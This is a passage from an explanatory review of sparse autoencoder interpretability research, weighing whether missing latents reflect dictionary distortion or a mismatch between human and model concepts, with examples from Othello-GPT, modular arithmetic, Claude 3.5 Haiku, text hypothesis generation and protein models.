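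Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched latents to tags and kept the 50 best pairs from each site. On several sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the better labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about as well as the top-scoring ones, as one would expect if feature splitting had spread a concept over several latents.

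These corrections show that a careless search can miss useful latents in a dictionary, but they can't establish how many concepts the dictionary lacks, because the average excludes any concept without a good latent.

### Concepts that are too rare

Anthropic's 2024 work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet found a simpler pattern, in which concepts that occurred less often in the training data were less likely to have a latent. The summary *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet* recounts that the model could name every London borough, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million latents. To look for a concept, such as the physicist Richard Feynman, they gave it to the model, generated descriptions of the five most active latents, and had a person judge whether any description matched.

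Rare concepts tend to go missing because they contribute little to the training loss. A latent that is active on one token in a billion can reduce the average reconstruction error by at most a billionth of the error on that token, so using the latent for something more common usually lowers the loss more. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum discussion, reports Anthropic's rule of thumb that a feature this rare needs a dictionary of about a billion latents.

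Even the boroughs may be missing partly for reasons other than limited room. A model can list them all without a separate variable for each if it builds the rarer ones from features for London, local government and the parts of a name. The search also relied on automatic descriptions, which proved unreliable in AxBench, so it may have missed some latents. Still, it is hard to explain without limited room why rarer boroughs are missing more often, since there is no obvious reason for their descriptions to be so much worse.

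### Sorting the absences

These results suggest three groups of missing concepts, each with a different likely cause. Rare concepts would be missing because the dictionary is too small to include them. Clearly defined, general concepts with many specific cases would be missing because of absorption and splitting, as the distortion view holds. Vague or value-laden concepts, whose labels depend on who assigns them, would be missing because the model has no matching feature, as the mismatch view holds.

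The listed results from the 113-task study allow a rough check. The table averages results from 29 of those tasks, using 128 latents from a dictionary with about 408 active per token. Kantamneni and colleagues did not group the tasks this way, and another reader might group them differently.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Linear probe (AUROC) | 128 latents (AUROC) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
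| Two-word phrases, such as "living room" | 7 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| Facts about named people, places and works | 12 | 0.935 | 0.924 | 0.011 |
| Reasoning with a fixed answer | 6 | 0.872 | 0.840 | 0.032 |
| Moral judgement, hate speech and emotion | 4 | 0.763 | 0.725 | 0.038 |

The gap grows as the tasks move from things a text mentions to judgements about it. Vagueness can't be the whole reason, although the pattern seems at first to favour the mismatch view. Whether an arithmetic answer is correct doesn't depend on anyone's values, yet the gap there was 0.041, about the same as for moral judgement. The arithmetic gap may exist because such questions are rare in the SAE's training text.

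The linear probe also does badly on most of the value-laden concepts, scoring only 0.722 on hate speech and 0.710 on sadness in tweets, so most of them are not recall failures. If annotators disagree about a concept, their labels limit how well any classifier can score, whatever the model represents. Harmful intent is unusual because it seems value-laden, yet a probe detects it almost perfectly. The large comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that harmful intent is missing from the dictionary because it is vague.

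The evidence only partly supports the prediction for the middle group, crisp concepts with many specific cases. The first-letter study showed absorption in one such concept, but others survive quite well. The best single latents had an AUROC of 0.989 for places in Italy and 0.978 for places in the United Kingdom, although both countries contain many towns that could have their own latents. For basketball players, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.995 for the linear probe. If absorption causes this gap, the latent should miss the most famous players, who are most likely to have their own latents, whereas if the dictionary is too small, the latent should miss obscure players.

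Some single-latent results fit none of the three groups. The best latent for recognising male historical figures, which scored 0.892, responds to references to women, so the probe classified figures as male when the latent was inactive. Another latent scored about 0.99 on three different news topics, apparently because it tracks text length. These latents scored well even though the dictionary lacks a latent for the concept itself.

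Limited room is therefore the best supported of the three causes, since Anthropic directly observed the link between how common a concept is and whether it goes missing, and the planted-feature experiments reproduce it. Absorption is well established for a few concepts, but nobody knows how many others it affects. The link between vagueness and mismatch is conjecture. A proper test would measure how common each concept is, how many narrower cases it has and how well annotators agree on it, and check which of these predicts the gap.

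### What a probe learns from human labels

In all these comparisons, a latent fails when it does worse than a probe trained on the human label. The probe's success shows that the label can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it.

In AxBench, the linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the latents did. The difference between average activations detected concepts as well as the probe and steered more than twice as well. Two directions can therefore detect a concept equally well but have very different effects on the model's behaviour.

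Poor steering doesn't prove the model lacks the feature, either. Suppose the first number in an activation is the concept's value plus an unrelated variable, and the second is that variable alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which recovers the concept exactly. But the model's own direction for the concept involves only the first number, so steering along the probe's direction also changes the unrelated variable. Jørgensen and Hansen make a related point about SAEs, so they treat the decoder's directions, not the encoder's weights, as the learned features.

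A grammar test in the 113-task study shows what fitting the label can mean when some labels are wrong. It is also the clearest case of one well-matched latent beating the linear probe, though it does not show that this happens generally. The latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its AUROC against the official labels was only 0.76. Some sentences on which it disagreed with those labels were plainly mislabelled, such as "He will can go", which the dataset counts as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority rejected about a quarter of the official labels. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than the linear probe did.

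This result favors the latent less than it seems to. Over all the sentences, the latent and the probe agreed with the vote about equally often, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones. Also, with only two possible labels, any classifier matches the vote whenever it departs from an official answer that lost the vote.

The vote is not a neutral standard either. One of the sentences that activated the latent most strongly was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did." The voting models also rejected it, but it is good English with an unusual word order. The latent may therefore track something closer to "oddly put" than "ungrammatical", and several language models seem to share this category. A probe trained on the official labels would learn to correct for the difference between this category and the linguist's, and the comparison would then count that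 difference as a failure of the dictionary.

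## Models that compute with variables people had not named

The latent for oddly worded sentences may match a category that the language model itself uses, but such a match is easier to check in models trained on small tasks. In one such model, a concept seemed to have no simple representation until researchers changed the concept.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In the board game Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input contained only lists of moves, such as "E3", and it learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, so it presumably tracked the board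 in some form.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, did very well. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probe but relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). The table gives the lowest error rate across layers.

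| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | – | 0.4% |

The new labels help because colour is a product of two simpler variables. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when $m \times t = 1$ and white when $m \times t = -1$. A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply them, and because the players alternate, $m$ alone carries almost no information about colour.

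The probe can still identify empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time, close to what both teams measured. A nonlinear probe can learn the multiplication, which is probably why it succeeded. A linear probe trained only on black's turns also predicts colour almost perfectly, and it works reasonably well on white's turns with its output reversed.

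Nanda and colleagues then checked whether the model used this variable. At each of 1,000 positions, they chose a disc and shifted the activations along the probe's direction to represent a change in the disc's owner. This reduced the average difference between the model's predicted moves and the legal moves on the altered board from 2.72 moves to 0.10. They also found attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, that attend only to one player's moves.

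*Mine* and *theirs* also suit the task better, because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) makes this point and reports an accuracy of up to 99.5% with the same labels.

Neel Nanda made this discovery without a dictionary. He noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on one player's turns, and to the opposite colours on the other's. This pattern suggested the new labels. A supervised probe then confirmed them, but a person had to specify the concept for it.

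Othello-GPT is the best example of a failure caused by the choice of concept, but it differs from the harmful-intent case because the linear probe for black and white also failed. On Gemma, the linear probe for harmful intent was almost perfect, so harmful intent can't be a product of two variables in the way that colour is. If the mismatch view is right about harmful intent, the concept must be close to a weighted sum of Gemma's features. Othello-GPT shows that a model's variables can differ from the obvious human ones, but it doesn't show that SAEs have recall failures when the human concept is a weighted sum of the model's features.

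### What dictionaries found in the same model

Once researchers had the right labels, they could check whether a dictionary had latents for them. For *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and as many on a similar chess model. The interpretable latents usually described the board relative to the player about to move. In chess, they were more like "my king is pinned" than "the white king is pinned". Someone who didn't know about the earlier result could have inferred from these dictionaries that the models divide pieces into mine and theirs.

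Karvonen and colleagues knew about this, so they took activations only from the token just before white's move, where "mine" and "white" mean the same thing. This kept the black-and-white mismatch out of their scores. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single latent for each piece on each square. Reconstruction measures how well all the latents that are at least 95% precise about some square together reproduce the whole board. The table gives the best results for each method.

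| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In Othello, the dictionary recovers a concept poorly even though the concept matches the model's own variable. A linear probe reads the variable almost perfectly, and interventions show that the model uses it, but the best single latents average only 0.52 on the coverage score. The Othello model is therefore some of the best evidence for the distortion view, as well as the best illustration of the mismatch view.

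The high reconstruction score indicates that the SAE has kept most of the information about the board and spread it over latents that are reliable when active but often inactive when they would apply. A latent for a common arrangement of several discs would behave this way, because it is active only when the whole arrangement is present, and its activation is then enough to determine the state of every square in the arrangement.

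*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes an earlier search for single latents that accurately classified the state of one square. The search found such latents for only 33 of the 192 possible square states. Other people who trained SAEs on Othello-GPT reported that latents in later layers often represented combinations of nearby squares, and that latents for single squares were more common in the middle layers.

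One of them suggested that this was reasonable. By the last layers, the model mainly needs to know which moves are legal, and that depends on combinations of squares. The combinations might then be the features, and the single squares might be leftover information that a probe can still read. If so, the dictionary would be only partly at fault. Nanda and colleagues changed the predicted moves by editing the model's representation of single squares, which is harder to explain if the model no longer uses them. But they edited every layer at once, so their result doesn't show which layers mattered.

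Even "mine on E4" may not be a basic variable. A linear probe for the board has 192 separate directions, one for each state of each square, with nothing to connect "mine on E4" to "mine on E5". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe with a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each state (mine, theirs or empty). It converts the activation into a matrix $B$ and scores each combination as

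$$r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with about 57,000 parameters, compared with about 98,000 for the linear probes. Edits made through it changed the predicted moves as intended. The vectors for the squares also formed a surface that showed the board's rows and columns, although the probe had received no information about which squares are neighbours.

Lee and colleagues also recovered the separately trained linear probes almost exactly from the new probe's parameters. They take this as a sign that directions may be projections of a richer structure. However, that version of the probe had as many dimensions as the board has squares, so it had enough freedom to copy the linear probes, which weakens the match as evidence. The smaller number of parameters is better evidence of shared structure, although the smaller probe still used 52 dimensions for 64 squares. If the model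 does compute with squares and owners as separate parts, an SAE can't represent that directly, because each latent has only one direction of its own.

### Addition by rotation

In other small models, the unfamiliar part is the arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. (Grokking is when a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples.) People usually add and then subtract the modulus if the total is too large. The network uses rotations. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi k a/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a frequency, and then combines two numbers with identities such as

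$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

This gives the angle of the sum. Each candidate answer $c$ gets a score proportional to $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. One frequency would not separate the candidates well. With $p$ = 113 and $k$ = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. With $k$ = 40, that same neighbour scores −0.61. The network adds the scores from several frequencies, so the correct answer scores clearly higher than the others.

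The team worked this out from the network's weights and activations, and confirmed it by removing particular frequencies. They didn't use a dictionary, and it isn't clear that one would have helped. Almost every number has a nonzero sine and cosine at every frequency, so these variables are nearly always active. A sparse dictionary would do better with latents for particular numbers or ranges of angles. Such latents would be easy to name but would explain little about how the network adds.

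Modular multiplication shows how much an analysis depends on the choice of variables. Earlier researchers analyzed networks trained on it using the same kind of frequencies, and the networks seemed to need all of them, which suggested a messier algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those researchers were using the wrong frequencies. When the modulus is prime, every nonzero number is a power of a single base, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7 and a base of 3, for example, 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Their product is 3⁸, which equals 3² because 3⁶ is 1, so the answer is 2. When the study used frequencies of the exponents instead, only a few frequencies mattered, and the neurons fell into clean groups by frequency.

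Both analyses used the same weights and activations. What had looked scattered became simple when the description matched the algorithm, as the mismatch view would predict. But the researchers found the better description in number theory. An SAE uses only straight directions and a preference for few active latents, neither of which would lead it to discrete logarithms.

### A circle of days

There is a better case for crediting dictionaries with the discovery of circles in language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) grouped an SAE's latents by the similarity of their directions, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. Some of the rebuilt activations formed circles. GPT-2, an early language model, had circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the century, each in order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

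This method needed no labels for days, so the dictionary helped find a variable that nobody had specified. But the researchers found it by looking at a group of latents together, since a single latent can't represent a circle. The method also assumes that similar directions belong together, which Bhalla and colleagues found to be unreliable for other curved concepts.

The more recent *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions whether the circle is the variable at all. It took 16-token excerpts from web text, each ending in a weekday, and measured where the activations fell on the plane of the circle. If the model used the whole circle, ordinary text might produce points between the days, perhaps for something between Wednesday and Thursday. At first it seemed to, because activations for the same day were typically 0.65 of the circle's radius from that day's centre, while the centres of neighbouring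 days were only 0.90 of the radius apart.

The preceding words could cause that spread by shifting all seven days by the same amount. To remove any shared shift, the study replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. It concludes that natural text does not systematically fill the regions between days.

If that is right, the case that SAEs break up the week is weaker. Bhalla and colleagues showed that moving an activation from Wednesday towards Thursday changes the output smoothly, but a network can respond smoothly to values it rarely produces itself. For ordinary text, seven latents, one for each day, may describe the model as well as a position on a circle does. The circular order could still matter when a model must work out which day comes four days after Friday. The same human concept might therefore fit the model's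 variable in one task but not in another.

### Arithmetic and line breaks in Claude

The best case for dictionaries comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. They used a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers from a small number of active latents, and traced how those latents affect one another. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the size of the answer, while a parallel route computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. Yet when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

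The dictionary revealed variables such as "roughly 90" and "6 plus 9". The researchers chose the task, but they did not have to label examples of these variables and train probes for them. They could interpret each latent by checking which pairs of numbers activated it, which would be much harder for a latent that concerns people's intentions.

Still, "ends in 6" might not be the simplest form of the variable. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that several other language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, including one that repeats every ten numbers. On that circle, 6, 16 and 26 share a position, and a latent for numbers ending in 6 would be active near it. The latents may therefore correctly describe what Claude does with 36 and 59 while splitting a single circular variable into ten parts.

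A later Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), found something similar in how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, a task that people hardly notice. Much text has line breaks at a fixed width, so to predict the next break, a model must know how many characters the current line already has and whether another word will fit. Haiku represents the character count as a position along a curve, and attention heads rotate this curve so that the model can compare the count with the line width.

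Each dictionary latent was active over a range of counts and covered one piece of the curve. The researchers used the latents to help find the variable, then averaged activations at known counts to see the shape of the whole curve. A researcher with only the list of latents would have seen several detectors for different line positions, and might have missed that the model rotates them all together.

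### Comparing categories directly

The variables in these examples, such as "mine", are easy to understand once somebody has pointed them out. The evidence for the mismatch view would be stronger if models also had categories that people lack, or drew the boundaries of familiar ones differently.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models' word representations with classic psychological data on which items people place in categories such as birds or furniture, and how typical they consider each item. Clusters of the representations matched the human categories much better than chance. The representations reflected typicality much less well, for instance that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models seem to represent broad categories similar to ours but to organise their members differently.

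This is only indirect evidence about recall failures. The researchers found the groups by clustering representations, and a cluster need not be a variable that the model computes with. Also, most tests would count a dictionary latent for birds as a success if it was active on both penguins and robins, regardless of whether the model represents one as a more typical bird than the other. Differences in typicality would matter more for a concept such as harmful intent, where classifying borderline cases correctly is nearly all that matters.

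The best evidence that models use categories people lack comes from AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the directions that another network could learn from and that described AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these concepts, and all four solved more test positions afterwards than before. With so few players, practice could explain part of the improvement, but they probably learned something from the concepts too.

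Nobody had named these concepts in advance, and they were found without an SAE. The search used AlphaZero's choices instead of human labels, so it targeted whatever distinguished the moves the program favoured. This is an advantage over an SAE's training loss, which rewards a latent for reconstructing activations whether or not the model's choices depend on it.

### Fifty variables and a giraffe

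An SAE can also make the opposite error by providing a clean latent for a human concept that the model doesn't use. A critic of SAEs made this argument in an online discussion, using the animal-drawing network mentioned earlier. The network reduces each request to fifty numbers, such as size and furriness, and its drawing layers have no variable for giraffes.

If researchers train an SAE on those layers, with requests for many different animals, its latents may well stand for "giraffe" and "elephant" because SAEs are trained to be sparse. All fifty variables matter for every animal, so a dictionary that matched them would need about fifty active latents each time, while a dictionary of animals needs one. An SAE limited to ten active latents can't give each of the fifty variables its own latent, but it can use one latent for a typical giraffe and several more to adjust for an unusual one.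 A larger dictionary might have a separate latent for "fat giraffe".

Every latent in the dictionary of animals is accurate and easy to name, but the dictionary doesn't show that the network can draw animals it never saw in training. Suppose the training pictures included no unicorns. Someone could still make the network draw one by setting the fifty variables to suitable values, because the drawing layers work with shapes and don't depend on a list of known animals.

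The critic thinks this problem is general. A good summary variable can vary independently of the others, just as the temperature of a gas can be high or low whatever its volume. A few such variables can describe a huge number of situations, so using them should help a network generalise. But they are active nearly all the time, and an SAE's objective favours variables that are rarely active. In another of the critic's examples, a vision model has just two variables, an object's size and how tree-like it is. An SAE might replace them with latents for a bush, a fir and a house, each covering only a region of the plane that the two variables define.

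This argument supports one part of the mismatch view, that models may not use the categories people expect, since the network draws giraffes without a feature for them. But it undermines the other part, the hope that a dictionary will reveal the categories the model does use, because here the dictionary matches the human concept very well and neither matches the model.

The Othello results look like a real case of this. The state of all 64 squares matters at every move, so the board is a dense set of variables that can combine in an enormous number of ways. The SAEs had few latents for single squares and many that seemed to stand for arrangements. One person who discussed those results suggested that if rows of discs of the same colour are common, an SAE can lower its loss by giving a row its own latent. This explanation fits less well with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that coverage was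 better with 8,192 latents than with 4,096, since a larger dictionary would be expected to move further towards specific arrangements. But coverage uses the best latent for each square, so a larger dictionary has more chances of a good match.

### Many tasks, one at a time

Another participant in the discussion thought the critique was good but argued that it applies much less to language models. The animal-drawing network does the same thing for every input, and fifty numbers are enough to describe everything it needs. A language model can do a huge number of tasks but usually does roughly one at a time. It never has to represent an animal's height in a drawing, the mood of a Latin verb and the current position in a piece of computer code in the same activation.

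Suppose that a language model performs 10,000 tasks, each with fifty variables. Giving every variable its own dimension would take 500,000 dimensions, and an activation has only a few thousand. But because most variables are inactive at any moment, the model can use the same dimensions for different tasks, which is called superposition. Size and furriness are always active within the animal task, but if that task comes up once in 10,000 inputs, they are active only that often. Variables that are dense within a task can therefore be sparse overall, so the sparsity assumption behind SAEs can hold even if every task works like the animal-drawing network.

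The limited size of the dictionary then helps the SAE find the variables. Giving each of the 10,000 tasks its fifty variables takes 500,000 latents, while giving each task 1,000 specific types, such as species of animal, takes ten million. An SAE with a million latents has room only for the variables. As conceded in the reply, the sparsity penalty still favours latents for specific types such as giraffes, but competition for space favours latents for the variables.

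Sam Marks gave a related reason for optimism in the same exchange. SAE training favors latents that combine well. If activations cluster around two directions and also around their sum, an SAE can cover all three clusters with two latents, so training pushes it to learn the two directions rather than their sum. This pressure is strongest when the dictionary is small. A larger dictionary has room for a latent for the sum as well, and absorption or a stronger sparsity penalty may then favor using that latent.

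In the example, dictionary size stops being a constraint at about ten million latents, and the dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were larger. But an SAE is unlikely to divide its latents equally among tasks. Since rare features do little to lower the training loss, it might give common tasks a latent for each specific type while leaving rare tasks without latents for even their basic variables. And if the SAE allows fewer than fifty active latents, it can't represent all of a task's variables at once, however many latents it has.

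The reply also assumes that a language model does roughly one thing at a time. That is plausible for Latin verbs and computer code, but some properties, such as tone, intended reader and formality, apply to nearly all text and can occur in almost any combination, like the size and furriness of an animal. A user's goal may be another such property, at least in a chat model, where every request has a purpose. If Gemma represents that goal with a few dense variables, an SAE could produce many recognisable latents for particular kinds of harmful request but none for the variables Gemma uses.

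## What each view implies for finding unexpected mechanisms

Because SAEs need no labels, they are a natural tool for finding mechanisms that nobody has thought of. A recall failure gives reason to doubt them for this use on the distortion view, but is somewhat encouraging on the mismatch view.

### Two arguments from the same failure

The pessimistic argument builds on the distortion view. When researchers check a dictionary against features a model is known to have, some are missing or split. The training loss doesn't depend on which features people can label, so the dictionary should also lose or split features that nobody has thought of.

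This argument generalises from a sample, and harmful intent is a poor sample because Gemma may have no such feature. Planted features, the first letters of words and the squares of an Othello board are better samples. They also show that SAEs are most likely to mishandle features that are rare, that cover many specific cases, or that are active nearly all the time. An SAE has a reasonable chance of learning a latent for an unexpected mechanism with none of these properties, but a worse chance if the mechanism operates only in unusual circumstances, such as when a model could avoid oversight.

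The optimistic argument builds on the mismatch view, which holds that the model's features differ from human concepts. Because an SAE learns without human labels, the argument goes, people will find features in its latents that they would never have looked for.

That conclusion also depends on the premise that the latents follow the model's features. Training without labels avoids imposing human categories on the latents, but it doesn't ensure that they match the model's features. A recall failure isn't evidence for the premise either, because it shows only that the latents don't match the human concept. If Gemma has no feature for harmful intent, the missing latent isn't a fault in the dictionary, but it doesn't support the dictionary either, because a dictionary of arbitrary clusters would probably lack that latent too. The experiments with random baselines and repeated training give reason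 to doubt the premise for many latents.

The two conclusions are compatible because a dictionary can reveal some unexpected mechanisms and still leave others out. Suppose a model has five such mechanisms, each dependent on one feature, and a dictionary has a 43% chance of recovering each feature, the rate for TopK in one of the planted-feature experiments. If the chances are independent, the dictionary has a 94% chance of containing at least one of the five features and a 1.5% chance of containing them all. It would be useful for finding unexpected mechanisms, but would provide very poor evidence that none remain.

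### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as tools for discovery by dividing published results into those where researchers chose a concept in advance and those where they looked for a concept that would answer a question. SAEs did poorly in the first group, which includes the 113-task comparison, AxBench, and an attempt to remove biosecurity knowledge from a model. They did better in the second group.

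The proposed explanation is that people have many good ways to act on a concept they can specify, but few ways to produce a manageable list of candidate concepts when they can't specify one. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* similarly recommends SAEs for analysing data because training without labels produces a large set of possible hypotheses. Peng and colleagues also value the precision of latents. If the latent for "rabbit" responded to all animals, it could not show that a model had chosen the word "rabbit" in advance. The narrowness that makes a dictionary miss broad concepts can therefore help with discovery.

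They don't treat the division as strict. They note that results on known concepts are improving, and accept that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could reasonably want less SAE research.

We can't tell from this pattern which view of recall failures is right, because the two kinds of task have different standards. In a detection test, every missed case counts against the dictionary, but a search for hypotheses succeeds if a few latents out of thousands lead to useful ones. Even a badly distorted dictionary might contain those few.

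### Headlines and speeches

One of their two main examples comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), in which largely the same team looked for properties of a text that predict an outcome. The website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article, and one task was to predict which would get more clicks. Another was to predict a speaker's party from speeches in the US Congress of 2005–07.

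The method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each text into one vector, and an SAE with roughly a thousand latents learns to rebuild those vectors.
2. A regression with a sparsity penalty picks the 20 latents that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model reads texts that activate each latent strongly or weakly and describes the difference in a phrase, which becomes the hypothesis.
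4. Another language model labels new texts for that phrase, and a regression tests whether the labels predict the outcome.

Across the headlines, the speeches and a set of restaurant reviews, 45 of 60 hypotheses were statistically significant on the new texts, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those about environmental problems got fewer.

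The speech results can be compared with an earlier study that listed the two- and three-word phrases most typical of each party. Those phrases alone predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from the SAE raised this to 0.74, and 28 of them still helped predict party after the regression controlled for the phrases. The hypotheses were also easier to understand than the phrases. For example, the earlier study listed "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, while the corresponding SAE hypothesis was criticism of oil companies.

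Movva and colleagues also prove how much predictive power a description can lose. Let $S(Z)$ be the gap in the average outcome between texts that activate a latent and texts that don't, and let $S(\hat Z)$ be the gap between texts that fit the description and texts that don't. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

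Precision and recall here measure how well the latent and its description agree. For a rarely active latent, the denominator is close to 1. The description for surprise and shock had a gap of 0.16. With a gap that small, a description needs precision and recall above about 84% before the inequality guarantees that it predicts anything. The inequality is a reason to expect the method to work, but the evidence comes from the test on new texts.

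The method and its success don't depend on the optimistic argument's missing premise. The outcomes studied are what Upworthy's readers clicked on and which party a politician belonged to, so a latent can be useful whether or not the embedding model has a matching feature. These results show that SAEs can help people learn about texts, but they provide little evidence about whether SAEs reveal a model's own mechanisms.

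### The planned rabbit

The other main example does concern a model's mechanisms. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Their dictionary, from the relative of the SAE that had revealed how the model adds, had 30 million latents across all the model's layers. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers expected Claude to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Instead, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

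They tested this by suppressing those latents and activating one for "green". This changed the final word when done at the line break but had no effect at other tokens. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. When they activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

This is much better evidence that these latents follow the model's features, because changing them altered Claude's writing in the expected way. But Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say that the dictionary may lack latents for the other planned words, or that Claude may not always plan. The choice between the distortion view and the mismatch view of harmful intent is the same, but the poem study had no probe to show that the information was present.

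Later researchers studied planning without a dictionary. *What's the Plan?* uses much simpler techniques and reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui trained linear probes on three families of open models. The probes detected the coming rhyme at the line break, and were more accurate in larger models. But when they intervened on the activations, Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a model might store its planned rhyme at another token.

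This sequence fits the division between known and unknown concepts. A dictionary gave strong evidence of planning in one model, and once people knew what to look for, they could test for it in other models with simpler methods. The probes also show why it is risky to treat every recall failure as a distortion. In most of these models, a dictionary with no latent for the planned rhyme at the line break might accurately reflect what the model uses there.

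### Unknown answers and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher didn't know it was the answer, even if the concept itself is as familiar as surprise. Planning a rhyme is also a familiar concept. Before they looked, Lindsey and colleagues had considered that the model might plan its rhymes, although they expected it to improvise.

These discoveries are real, but they don't show that dictionaries reveal concepts people lack, which is the optimistic argument's conclusion. If the strongest version of the mismatch view is right, some latents should be useful for explaining a model even though no existing phrase describes them well.

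The method used on headlines would tend to reject such latents, because it replaces each latent with a short description and then tests the description. If no ordinary phrase fits the latent, the description will be inaccurate and the hypothesis will probably fail. Movva and colleagues recognise that a description may be poor because nobody has found the right phrase or because none exists. Their results can't reveal many concepts that no phrase fits, because the method accepts only hypotheses that a language model can put into words and recognise in new texts.

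### Latents without a label in proteins

Proteins are a more promising place to look, because a model might detect patterns in them that biologists have missed. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. Each of ESM-2's six layers has 320 neurons, and each SAE had 10,240 latents. They compared the latents with 433 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins.

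Up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a concept well, covering as many as 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons covering 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs, no latents matched these biological concepts, although hundreds matched individual amino acids, the units that make up proteins. The biological matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 has learned. Similar tests on language models have given less clear results.

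A recall failure can depend heavily on how researchers count. One latent is active at two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long, and it was never active outside such a region. Because the database labels every amino acid in the region, the latent's recall was only 0.011. When Simon and Zou counted a region as found if the latent was active anywhere inside it, recall rose to 1.0. The dictionary had a latent that reliably indicated the region, but none that marked its full extent.

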